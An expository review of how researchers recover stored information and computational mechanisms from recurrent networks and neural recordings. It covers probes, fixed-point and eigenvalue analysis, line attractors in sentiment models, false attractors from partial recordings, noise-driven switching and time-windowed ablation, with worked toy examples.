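Neuroscientists studying memory faced the problem of where information is stored. The brain might hold an item in mind for a few seconds by keeping certain neurons firing, which was long the leading explanation. But synapses, the connections between neurons, can stay stronger for a while after use, so the brain could also hold the item in its connection strengths while firing returns to normal. Researchers call this activity-silent memory. Suppose two connections start at strength 1.0, and seeing a red light raises the first to 1.5, while a green light raises the second by the same amount. Once the neurons are quiet again, a probe on their activity finds no trace of the colour.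 If a neutral pulse of size 1 then passes through both connections, the responses are 1.5 and 1.0 after a red light and the reverse after a green one, so a probe can read the colour from them.

Simulated recurrent networks with synapses of this kind learn to hold information silently if the delay is short. When the task also requires them to transform the information, persistent activity emerges during training, and it increases with the amount of transformation required. Silent storage therefore seems better suited to holding information than to transforming it. A complete snapshot of such a network has to include the connection strengths, much as one of a language model has to include the keys and values of earlier tokens.

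Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case in which the recorded activations contained the information but ordinary probes could not read it. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. All the networks learned the task, repeating between 95% and 100% of sequences correctly. While repeating, each network received its own previous output as input.

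Networks with 512 or more units mostly stored each position in its own set of directions, as many interpretability methods assume. Networks with 48 or 64 units used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and marked its position by how strongly they stored it. The first symbol entered the hidden state at full strength, and each later one more weakly than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the strongest symbol to read the next.

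Their toy version of the idea shrinks each symbol to 0.4 times the size of the one before. Take three positions and only two symbols, a and b. The three sizes are then 1, 0.4 and 0.16, and the amount stored along a's direction is the sum of the sizes at the positions where a occurs:

| Sequence | Amount along a | Amount along b |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 1.56 | 0 |
| aab | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| aba | 1.16 | 0.40 |
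| abb | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| baa | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| bab | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| bba | 0.16 | 1.40 |
| bbb | 0 | 1.56 |

The eight states lie on a straight line, and a linear probe can only cut that line at one point. A cut between abb and baa identifies the first symbol perfectly. The third symbol alternates down the table, so the best single cut gets it right for only five of the eight sequences. The network can still recover the third symbol because it decodes one symbol at a time. Starting from the state for abb, it outputs a because the amount along a is larger, then receives a as its next input and subtracts 1 from that amount. That leaves 0 along a and 0.56 along b, so it outputs b and subtracts 0.4. The remaining 0.16 along b makes it output b again.

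In the real 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences from the hidden state, and a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer recovered 4%. A probe that decodes one symbol at a time, removing each before decoding the next, recovered 97%. Csordás and colleagues also tested the idea by replacing one symbol with another in the hidden state. They added the difference between the two symbols' directions, scaled for the position, and 87% of these edits produced the intended sequence. Edits based on a separate set of directions for each symbol, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, worked at most 1% of the time.

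The network can use this format because it receives its own outputs as inputs. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks without this feedback, the networks still learned the task, but a linear probe now recovered 89% of sequences. Whether a linear probe could read the snapshot therefore depended on feedback that occurs only after the snapshot is taken.

It is unclear how common such storage is. An onion representation works well for reciting a list in order but poorly for looking up the fifth item directly. In networks with 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered 99% of sequences. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models may also face pressure to compress, because they represent many features in a comparatively small residual stream, but did not test this.

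### Correct states with the wrong dynamics

So far the danger has been that a probe fails. Zang and colleagues studied what a successful probe leaves open. They used a system whose hidden states and laws are both known, the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulses of a squid's nerve fibre. In these equations, the current through the cell's membrane depends on its voltage V and on three hidden quantities between 0 and 1, called gates. The gate n controls the flow of potassium, and m and h control the flow of sodium. Each gate x obeys the same kind of law:

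dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)

Here x∞(V) is the value the gate approaches at voltage V, and τ(V) is the time it takes to get most of the way there. The gate m is the fastest, with a τ of at most half a millisecond in the simulations.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings using current clamp, where the experimenter injects a current and measures the voltage, and voltage clamp, where the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. They trained networks to compress the last 15 milliseconds of current and voltage into a few numbers, the latent state, and to predict the next 20 milliseconds from it. They built into the main design the assumption that the latent numbers relax towards values set by the voltage, as real gates do. But they never gave the networks the gates' values or used those values to choose between models.

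Once a model was final, they fitted what they call a chart, a regression that takes the latent state and the voltage and returns the three gates. A chart is a probe that also receives the voltage. They then ran four tests:

- **Response prediction:** Does the model predict current and voltage?
- **State recovery:** Does the chart return the right gates on new recordings from familiar kinds of experiment?
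- **Protocol transfer:** Does the same chart work on kinds of experiment that were absent from training?
- **Agreement of dynamics:** When the latent state moves, do the decoded gates change at the rate the Hodgkin–Huxley equations require?

In the last test, they compared the rate of change of the decoded gates with the true rate. By the chain rule, the decoded gates change at the rate (∂r/∂z) dz/dt + (∂r/∂V) dV/dt, where r is the chart and z is the latent state.

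The table gives the main results for models with three, five and six latent dimensions. Prediction error is relative to the normal spread of the responses. R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The last two columns come from the same voltage-clamp samples.

| Latent dimensions | Prediction error | Gates in new kinds of experiment, R² | Value of m, R² | Rate of change of m, R² |
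|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.378 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 0.841 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

Prediction error fell from 0.632 with one dimension to 0.455 with three, and five training runs from different random starts gave almost the same error. The three gates could be recovered from the three-dimensional charts with an average R² of 0.995 on familiar kinds of experiment, but only 0.378 on new kinds. The consistent error and close fit on familiar experiments were therefore not enough to show that the network had rediscovered the gates. Extra dimensions greatly improved the fit on new kinds of experiment, even though nearly all the variation in the latent state still lay along three directions.

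Adding dimensions did not make the chart capture the dynamics. With six dimensions, it still predicted m almost perfectly, but R² for m's rate of change averaged 0.109 and varied widely between training runs.

Part of the high score for m comes from the voltage. In voltage clamp, the voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976, because the gate is usually close to the value it approaches at that voltage. The latent state removes 67% to 77% of the remaining error. The voltage's contribution is clearer in current clamp, where the model has to predict the voltage itself. With three dimensions, R² for m was 0.894 when the chart received the measured voltage and 0.410 when it received the model's prediction.

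The test can detect correct dynamics. When Zang and colleagues hid the true gates behind known changes of coordinates, the same procedure recovered the rate of change of m with an R² of 0.970 or higher. Larger charts didn't close the gap, and neither did training charts to match both the values and the rates. Those charts lost 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on the gates, and their error on the rates stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, where always predicting no change would score 1.

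Other kinds of network had the same problem. In S4D, a sequence model and the best predictor among them, R² was 0.993 for m but 0.406 for its rate of change. R² for the rate of change was higher for the slower gates, at about 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h in the three-dimensional models, so these models did learn something about the dynamics.

The form of the gate law explains why a fast gate is hard. Write x̂ for the decoded gate, e = x̂ − x for its error, and f(x, V) for the true rate of change. The error in the rate splits exactly into two parts:

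dx̂/dt − f(x, V) = [dx̂/dt − f(x̂, V)] + [f(x̂, V) − f(x, V)]

The first bracket is the difference between how the decoded gate moves and how a real gate would move from the same value. The second bracket equals −e/τ, because f is (x∞ − x)/τ. With an error e of 0.01, the second bracket is only −0.002 per millisecond when τ is 5 milliseconds, but −0.1 when τ is 0.1 milliseconds. In the latter case, if the first bracket is +0.1, the two cancel and the dynamics appear error-free. If it is −0.1, the total doubles to −0.2. Two charts that decode the gates equally accurately can therefore differ greatly in how accurately they capture the rates of change.

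In one analysis of the three-dimensional models, the second part was about three times as large as the first, which suggests that small decoding errors, magnified by the short τ, caused most of the error. But decoding errors don't explain the results of another test, in which Zang and colleagues started the model and the true equations from the same decoded value of m and compared the changes over the next 0.1 milliseconds. R² for the change was 0.14 in the three-dimensional models and 0.335 for S4D. R² for the next value of m was at least 0.998 in every model, because the gate barely moves in so short a time. Tests of next-state prediction should therefore compare the learned model with a baseline that predicts no change.

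These results concern particular models and charts in a simulation, and a better chart might exist. They still count against the common inference that a network simulates some part of the world because a probe can read it accurately from the activations. If a probe reads a variable of the outside world with 99% accuracy, that supports the claim that the variable is in the activations, but a separate test is needed to show whether the network also updates it by the right law.

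### Mechanisms inferred from partial recordings

Neuroscientists often record some of the neurons in a circuit, train a recurrent network to reproduce the recording, and then study the trained network in place of the circuit. In 2024 Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this procedure on simulated circuits with known wiring. Two of the circuits kept a running total of their input, and both followed the same equation:

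τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

Here z is the activity of the neurons, u the input, b the input weights and J the matrix of connections. Without connections, activity fades with time constant τ. The circuits differed in how J prevents this. In a line attractor, activity along one direction feeds back into itself just strongly enough to cancel the fading, so the total stays constant. In a feedforward chain, each group of neurons passes the signal to the next without feedback. The memory lasts for roughly τ times the number of groups because the signal takes time to travel through them.

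Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well and had one direction in which activity decayed more than 64 times as slowly as in any other. Earlier work had accepted a ratio of 2 as the sign of an approximate line attractor. That diagnosis was correct for the first circuit, but the model fitted to the chain contained a feedback loop that the chain itself did not have.

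This happens in the smallest possible chain, where neuron 2 drives neuron 1, both receive independent noise, and we record only neuron 1. With an unlimited recording, Qian and colleagues' formula for the best fit gives neuron 1 a self-connection of strength 1/3, although the real strength is 0. Neuron 1 tends to be active when neuron 2 is active, so the fit attributes neuron 2's drive to neuron 1 itself. With a chain of three neurons, the strength rises to 7/15. Qian and colleagues prove that as the chain grows while the number of recorded neurons stays fixed, the strongest feedback in the fitted model approaches 1, the value for a perfect line attractor.

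The errors are mainly false attractors, not missed ones. When the connections were symmetric, partial recording did not create slow directions, and the fitted models correctly reproduced real line attractors. False attractors arose in circuits that amplify signals temporarily without storing them in a loop. In nonlinear versions, the fitted models also acquired fixed points and limit cycles that the original circuits lacked. Four fitting methods made errors of this kind with 5% or 10% of the neurons recorded, and adding hidden units to stand in for the missing neurons did not prevent them. Delay embeddings did not appear to separate the two running-total circuits either. This is compatible with Takens's theorem, which guarantees a distorted copy of the trajectory but not recovery of the wiring.

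Recording more neurons helps, but explaining dynamics takes many more than decoding does. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode a variable almost optimally from one moment's activity, while predicting a network's trajectory over seconds may require millions. In the paper's simple model of a memory with two stable states, the error in the estimated dynamics is proportional to how long the memory lasts and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A memory that lasts ten times as long therefore takes a hundred times as many neurons to reach the same error, as long as the recorded neurons remain a small part of the network.

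Leaving out a circuit's input can mislead as badly as leaving out one of its neurons. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish that responds to moving stripes, and recorded all 36 units of the circuit they wanted to explain. When they gave the circuit's true update rule the past activity but no visual input, it predicted worse than a naive baseline that carried the average past activity forward. A researcher who ranked models by prediction error alone would therefore have rejected the correct one. The true rule predicted poorly because the circuit goes quiet without input, while the stripes had kept it active in the recordings.

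Supplying the visual input fixed that problem, but a model could still predict well with the wrong connections between units. Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and improve thousands of lines of candidate code, guided by prediction error. The best programs beat standard forecasting methods on familiar stimuli, but their connections were wrong and they failed on a new combination of movements. When the researchers also supplied a wiring diagram, which shows which connections exist but not their strengths, the search found a model whose connections had the right signs and nearly the right strengths.

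Most neuroscientists have no complete wiring diagram, but they can disturb a circuit and see how it responds. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) studied what such interventions can establish. They simulated three models of how a brain makes a decision. In the first, the input pushes activity away from a single resting point; in the second, activity accumulates along a line attractor; and in the third, it falls into one of two wells, one for each choice. The three models can produce trajectories that an observer cannot tell apart. The researchers set hidden variables to chosen values at random times and fitted models to the results. A nonlinear model recovered all three mechanisms. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the two wells into a single fixed point, because a linear system cannot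 have two separate wells.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, interventions identify the hidden variables and their dynamics, except for the order, scale and zero point of each variable. For every pair of hidden variables, some intervention has to set one and leave the other alone. Different hidden states must also produce different observations once the noise is removed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the rotating point when we record only its first coordinate. Researchers can set any activation in an artificial network, but whether their observations distinguish all the states depends on how much of the network they record.

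## How can a recurrent computation be recovered from a network's dynamics?

Researchers know an artificial network's full update rule, but it is usually too large to understand directly. A network of 1,000 fully connected units has a million recurrent weights, and it can behave differently in different regions of its state space, the set of all its possible states. Researchers therefore often look for the few states that the update rule leaves unchanged, or nearly so, and describe how the network's state changes near each one.

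### Fixed points and eigenvalues

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a procedure for trained networks. For a network that updates in steps, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on its task and pick several hundred of the states it visits as starting points.
2. Hold the input x constant, often at zero. From each starting point, adjust the state h (not the weights) to make q = ½‖f(h, x) − h‖² as small as possible. This is half the squared distance the network moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point.
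3. At each state found, compute the Jacobian J. A small displacement d from a fixed point becomes approximately Jd after one step and Jᵏd after k steps.
4. Find the eigenvalues of J. Along certain directions, J only multiplies a displacement by a number λ, the eigenvalue. The displacement shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that it also rotates.

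Researchers call each such direction, together with its eigenvalue, a mode. An eigenvalue converts into a memory time, the number of steps a displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its size:

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory time of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100. Small differences between eigenvalues near 1 therefore produce large differences in memory time.

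The one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) shows why step 2 searches for fixed points instead of running the network. It has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The Jacobian is a single number, 0.17 at the outer two points and 2 at 0, so the outer points are attractors and 0 is unstable. Starting from 0.1, the network passes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 on its way to 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it ends at −0.96. The network can therefore store one bit, with 0 as the boundary between the two values. Minimising q from 0.1 finds this boundary, but running the network doesn't, because the state moves away from it.

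In larger networks, many of the important unstable fixed points are saddles, which attract the network's state along some directions and repel it along others. Sussillo and Barak found them in a network of 1,000 units that remembered three bits. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and its own output, which had to keep the sign of the latest pulse. They searched from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

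To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of a pulse that should flip one bit. The trajectory passed closer to a saddle each time until a large enough pulse pushed it across, and it settled at the new memory. A probe trained on the eight resting states could read all three bits, but the pulse size needed to flip one can be found only from the saddle and its unstable direction, not from those states.

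A network can also compute with points that are only approximately fixed. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, each of which could take any value within a range. This requires remembering two continuous quantities, and the ideal solution is a plane of fixed points. The trained network had only two fixed points, but it also had many slow points, where q is small but not zero, and these formed a two-dimensional surface. The state drifted along this surface over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, so the drift was too slow to matter for the task. A search for only exact fixed points would have missed the surface that stored the memory.

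The choice of input in step 2 matters too. In a third network, a constant input selected which of 51 frequencies of sine wave the network produced. The network's fixed points existed only while that input was on. For each frequency, one fixed point lay in the middle of the oscillation, and the imaginary part of its unstable eigenvalues closely matched the frequency. The network's state circled this point at a distance, so ordinary snapshots of the running network would not have included the point that best explained its motion.

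Sussillo and Barak's networks ran in continuous time, where a displacement fades if its eigenvalue has a negative real part. Simulating such a network in steps of length Δ by the simplest method changes an eigenvalue μ to 1 + Δμ. With μ = −1, a step of 0.1 gives 0.9, so the displacement still fades, but a step of 3 gives −2, so it doubles in size at every step. Caruso and Jarne (2023), in *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling*, note that a fixed point that is stable in the stepped version is also stable in the continuous one, but the reverse does not always hold. They add that the eigenvalues guarantee stability only near the fixed point.

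### A running tally of positive and negative words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the procedure to a practical task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it keeps and what it overwrites. The activity of this LSTM's individual units looks hard to interpret, but two or three directions account for about 90% of the variation in its hidden state.

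With zero input, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve that pointed in the same direction as the network's output weights. When they started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. This is as expected of a line attractor, where the state moves quickly to the line and then stays where it is, so its position along the line can store a number.

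The eigenvalues show how long each mode retains the effect of an input. The slowest mode had a memory time of about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the rest less. By the end of an average review, which had about 175 words, the slowest mode retains 84% of the effect of the first word, and a mode with a memory time of 100 words retains 17%. A mode with a memory time of 10 words would retain practically nothing.

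To see what a word adds to the tally, write Δh for the displacement from a fixed point and J_in for the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. Near the fixed point, the update is approximately linear:

Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + J_in x(t)

A word x therefore contributes J_in x at once and Jᵏ J_in x after k more steps. We can split this contribution into modes:

Jᵏ J_in x = Σ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_in x)

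The right eigenvector rₐ is the direction in which mode a appears in the hidden state. The left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of the word's immediate effect enters that mode. For the slowest mode, λ is nearly 1, so a word's contribution is about r₁(ℓ₁ · J_in x) whether it comes early or late in the review.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed ℓ₁ · J_in x for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At fixed points all along the line, positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector r₁ pointed along the line. Positive words therefore push the state towards one end of the line, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words leave it roughly in place.

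A probe trained on the hidden states could read the same tally, probably with high accuracy. It would not show whether the tally persists through a long run of neutral words, how much "great" adds to it, or whether "great" adds as much to a good review as to a bad one. We can work these out from the fixed points, eigenvalues and left eigenvectors, which correspond to the rule "add the new input" in the running sum.

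Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this mechanism in nearly all their combinations of network and dataset, though one simple recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation instead. Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory*, found a similar mechanism in a different kind of network trained on film reviews. That network had one eigenvalue near 1, and a single direction accounted for 98% of the variation in its state. With more than two classes, a network has to store more than one number. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for N classes form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

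A tally can't be the whole explanation, because it ignores the word order that distinguishes "not bad, great" from "not great, bad". On Yelp, the LSTM reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a standard classifier based only on which words occur. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks had an additional way of handling phrases such as "not bad". However, the accuracy gap is small, and on the IMDb film reviews the word-based classifier beat all four recurrent networks.

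*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for such a mechanism in an artificial task where "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor with one eigenvalue near 1, but it also had modes that decayed much faster, which the analysis linked to "extremely" and "not". The earlier study had set such modes aside to focus on the slowest one. A mode with a long memory time can carry information to the end of a text, but one that lasts four words can still change what the network adds to its tally.

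### The same push, with different results

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used fixed-point analysis to explain how a network can respond to one input and ignore another. They trained two monkeys to watch moving, coloured dots and use an eye movement to report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. A standard explanation is that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the decision forms.

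The recordings did not support this for motion. Strong motion that the monkey had to ignore affected prefrontal activity more than moderate motion that it had to report. Yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the relevant motion had a large one. So researchers could decode the motion well from a snapshot in either case, but they could not tell from the signal's strength whether the motion would influence the decision.

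Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. When cued for motion, the network accumulated evidence for one choice or the other along a line of fixed points. When cued for colour, it used another such line in a different region of state space. A brief pulse of motion pushed the state a similar distance along the line in both contexts. After the pulse, the state moved further in the same direction if motion was relevant, and slid back if it was not.

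A toy version with two coordinates shows how this works. Let s be the position along the line, and w a second coordinate that halves at every step. With the cue for motion, s changes by +0.5w per step. With the cue for colour, it changes by −0.5w. A pulse of motion adds 1 to both coordinates:

| Steps after the pulse | w, either cue | s, cue for motion | s, cue for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
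| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The dot product of a pulse with the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 gives the final position in advance. With the motion cue, this eigenvector is (1, 1), so the pulse (1, 1) ends at 1 + 1 = 2. With the colour cue, it is (1, −1), so the same pulse ends at 1 − 1 = 0. A colour pulse of (1, −1) ends at 0 with the motion cue and at 2 with the colour cue. Mante and colleagues call this left eigenvector the selection vector. In their network, it was perpendicular to the irrelevant input along the whole line.

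At step 0, s and w are the same whichever cue the network received, so no probe on these two numbers could predict whether the motion will count. A complete snapshot of the trained network would reveal the cue, because the state is in a different region for each cue.

The toy version also shows how activity that doesn't encode the decision can affect it. A researcher who kept only s, because it represents the evidence so far, would discard the coordinate that determines where s ends up. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* examines this possibility in recurrent networks fitted to neural recordings, and separates the directions that encode stimuli and choices from the rest.

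The trained network did not match the monkeys perfectly, because its motion and colour signals lasted until the end, whereas the monkeys' signals faded before the dots disappeared. The recordings of colour signals from one monkey were also too ambiguous to rule out early filtering.

### Where linear approximations break down

All these explanations replace the network near a fixed point with a linear system. The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this when no eigenvalue of the linear system has a magnitude of exactly 1. Close enough to the fixed point, the network then behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation.

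A perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For example, the update rules h − h³ and h + h³ both have a fixed point at 0 with an eigenvalue of 1, and their linear approximations there leave every state unchanged. But under the first rule, a state that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.375 and continues toward 0, while under the second it moves to 0.625 and continues away from 0. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) acknowledges this gap in the theory but reports that it has not caused major problems in practice. Researchers can check for such problems by running the original network from states near the supposed attractor, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did.

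Smith and colleagues also note that, in practice, the search returns several fixed points but doesn't determine which one to use for a given state. Researchers usually take the nearest. In the one-unit network tanh(2h), the state 0.45 is nearer to 0 than to 0.96. The linear approximation at 0 predicts a next state of 0.90, and the one at 0.96 predicts 0.87. The true next state is 0.72, so neither is accurate in the region between the two points, where the state moves toward 0.96.

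Errors in the linear approximation also accumulate over many steps. For the LSTM trained on Yelp, the approximation at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of about 10% of the state's size. As with the nerve-fibre models, this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline that predicts no change. The approximate and true trajectories eventually diverged, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. The task was therefore nearly linear, and the drop in accuracy came from approximating this particular network.

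Smith and colleagues propose training a recurrent network jointly with a second network that takes the current state and returns a nearby fixed point. The linear approximation of the recurrent network at that point then computes the next state. The training objective rewards task performance, and penalises both returned points that are not fixed and approximate states that differ from the real ones. On a three-bit memory task, the resulting linear system could run through whole trials by itself. Its average error was much lower than that of the standard method, even though the standard method was given the true state at every step.

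Co-training removes the separate search for fixed points and the ambiguity about which one to use. But the penalties also push the network towards solutions that linear approximations describe well. Co-training is therefore useful for building an interpretable network for a task or a set of recordings, but not for explaining a network that has already been trained.

Researchers can also use networks that are exactly linear within each region of state space. Brenner and Koppe studied networks in which only P of the units are nonlinear, each outputting its value if positive and 0 otherwise. The signs of these P units divide the state space into 2ᴾ regions, and the update rule is linear in each. This lets researchers calculate fixed points and their stability exactly, and see when the state crosses into another region.

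One of these networks also shows that a memory can rely on a cycle instead of fixed points. The network had a single nonlinear unit and learned to repeat a sequence of eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps. Without input, its state ran through a cycle of exactly 100 steps, half the delay. A search for fixed points would have missed this cycle, and it would also miss a cycle that runs through an agent's surroundings.

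### Switches triggered by noise

A network can also compute with its noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a small number of hidden states. The simplest of these models has two hidden states and switches between them with a probability of 5% at each step, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average. It almost always outputs a 1 in one state and a 3 in the other.

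The networks Torre and colleagues analysed had 150 units and received 100 zero-mean random numbers at every step. Training compared large batches of the networks' output sequences with sequences from the target model. The networks learned to match how often each output occurred, how often the output changed, and which output followed which.

When Torre and colleagues removed the noise from such a network, its activity always settled at the same fixed point, whatever state it started from. One would instead expect an attractor for each hidden state, like the eight attractors of the three-bit memory, with noise occasionally moving the network from one to another. With the noise present, the activity moved around a closed loop in one direction. The noise pushed it outwards and the recurrent connections pulled it back in, so stronger noise made the loop larger. The activity moved slowly through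 some parts of the loop and quickly through the others, and each slow part corresponded to a different output.

Torre and colleagues started many short runs from each location and measured how long it took for the most likely output to change. This divided the state space into three zones:

| Zone | Average steps until the output changes | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | Nearly all directions are stable, and noise moves the state around |
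| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | A few unstable directions push the state away from the cluster |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves almost deterministically to the next cluster |

They then ran the network 30 times from the same state with different noise. Runs that started in a transition stayed close together, while runs that started in a cluster spread out, with some crossing the kick-zone and others staying behind. A snapshot taken in a transition is therefore nearly enough to predict the coming switch. In a cluster, even a complete snapshot can give only probabilities, because the timing of the switch depends on noise that has not arrived yet.

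In the network trained on two hidden states, six units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, start the switches. They form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. Each unit outputs zero until its total input becomes positive. This total is far below zero in a cluster but close to zero in the kick-zone, so a little noise there can activate the unit. The three units in a group excite each other and inhibit the other group. The kick neurons receive input from two larger populations, about 70 units in all, which accumulate the noise over time.

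Torre and colleagues tested this account with interventions, comparing each altered run with an unaltered one that had the same starting state and noise. When they silenced the kick neurons, the state stayed trapped in its cluster. It also stayed trapped when they left the kick neurons intact but removed the noise that reached the larger populations. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or this noise made the state overshoot the next cluster. The same changes to units outside these populations did not stop the switching. These results are good evidence that accumulated noise causes the switches by activating the kick neurons.

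Fixed-point analysis alone would have been misleading here. With the input set to zero, it finds one attractor, which would suggest that the network forgets everything. Zero is the average input and is often a reasonable choice, but the average effect of noise on a nonlinear network differs from the effect of the average input. For example, if a unit outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and the input is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, the input averages 0 but the output averages 0.5. Torre and colleagues found a similar effect in the networks. The part of the response proportional to the noise averages out, but a part that grows with the noise's variance remains and helps sustain the loop.

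The sine-wave network had a related problem, because its fixed points disappeared without its input. Holding the input at its actual value during the search solved this. Noise has no single value to hold fixed, so Torre and colleagues had to run the network many times from each region.

It is less clear how faithfully the networks imitate the hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is equally likely to switch at every step, however long it has been in its current state. The networks have to accumulate noise before switching, so they switch roughly periodically. Two systems can match in how often one output follows another but differ in the distribution of time they spend in a state before switching. The interventions explain how the networks switch, but the matching frequencies don't show that the networks reproduce the models' timing exactly.

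### Ablation in time windows

Torre and colleagues silenced units for a whole run, which shows whether a unit matters but not when it matters. If silencing a unit ruins performance on a memory task, the unit might write the item to memory at the start, store it, or read it out at the end.

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) silences units only during chosen windows of time. In a delay task, for example, a unit that writes the item matters only in the first window, while a unit that stores it matters throughout the delay. The paper combines these ablations with Jacobians computed along the trajectory instead of at fixed points.

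The Jacobian at a given time step describes how each unit affects every other in the current state. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the effect of a small change now on the state several steps later. In the one-unit network tanh(2h), starting from 0.1, the derivatives at the first five steps are 1.92, 1.72, 1.19, 0.54 and 0.25. A small change in the starting state grows to 3.9 times its original size after three steps and shrinks to about half that original size after five. The derivatives at the fixed points, 2 and 0.17, don't show when growth turns into decay. The calculation doesn't require a nearby fixed point, so nobody has to choose one. However, the result is valid only for small changes to that trajectory, and another input may give a different result.

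The method recovered the known circuits in an artificial network whose activity forms a bump on a ring, including when the bump travels or jumps. The researchers also applied it to a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, trained on a version of the bit-memory task in which a context signal changes what the network should do. Recurrent excitation dominated the circuit that held the memory, and inhibitory units contributed when a bit switched. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same while a separate gating circuit rearranged its effective connections, a difference that averaging over the whole run would hide.

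A 2026 successor, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, reports that the method recovers the relevant circuits with high precision in tasks with known mechanisms, and withstands disturbances better than selecting units by correlation. It also applies the method to anatomically constrained networks trained on recordings from the visual system. It reports that VIP cells, a type of inhibitory cell, contribute at particular times to these networks' response to unexpected images. This result describes the fitted networks, and the false attractors in the previous section show why the real circuit may work differently.

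Windowed ablation also has the usual problems of silencing units, such as missing information that the network stores redundantly. Setting a unit to zero can also push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and a failure in that state may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. A short window limits how long the unit is silenced, but the altered state carries over and can affect steps after the window closes.

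### Separating recurrence from input

A network's state can change because of its own feedback or a new input. These causes are hard to separate in brain recordings because the input to the recorded area is usually unknown. The explanation of the monkeys' behaviour depends on this distinction. In Mante and colleagues' network, the cue could not change the strength of the motion and colour inputs, so the selection had to happen in the recurrent dynamics.

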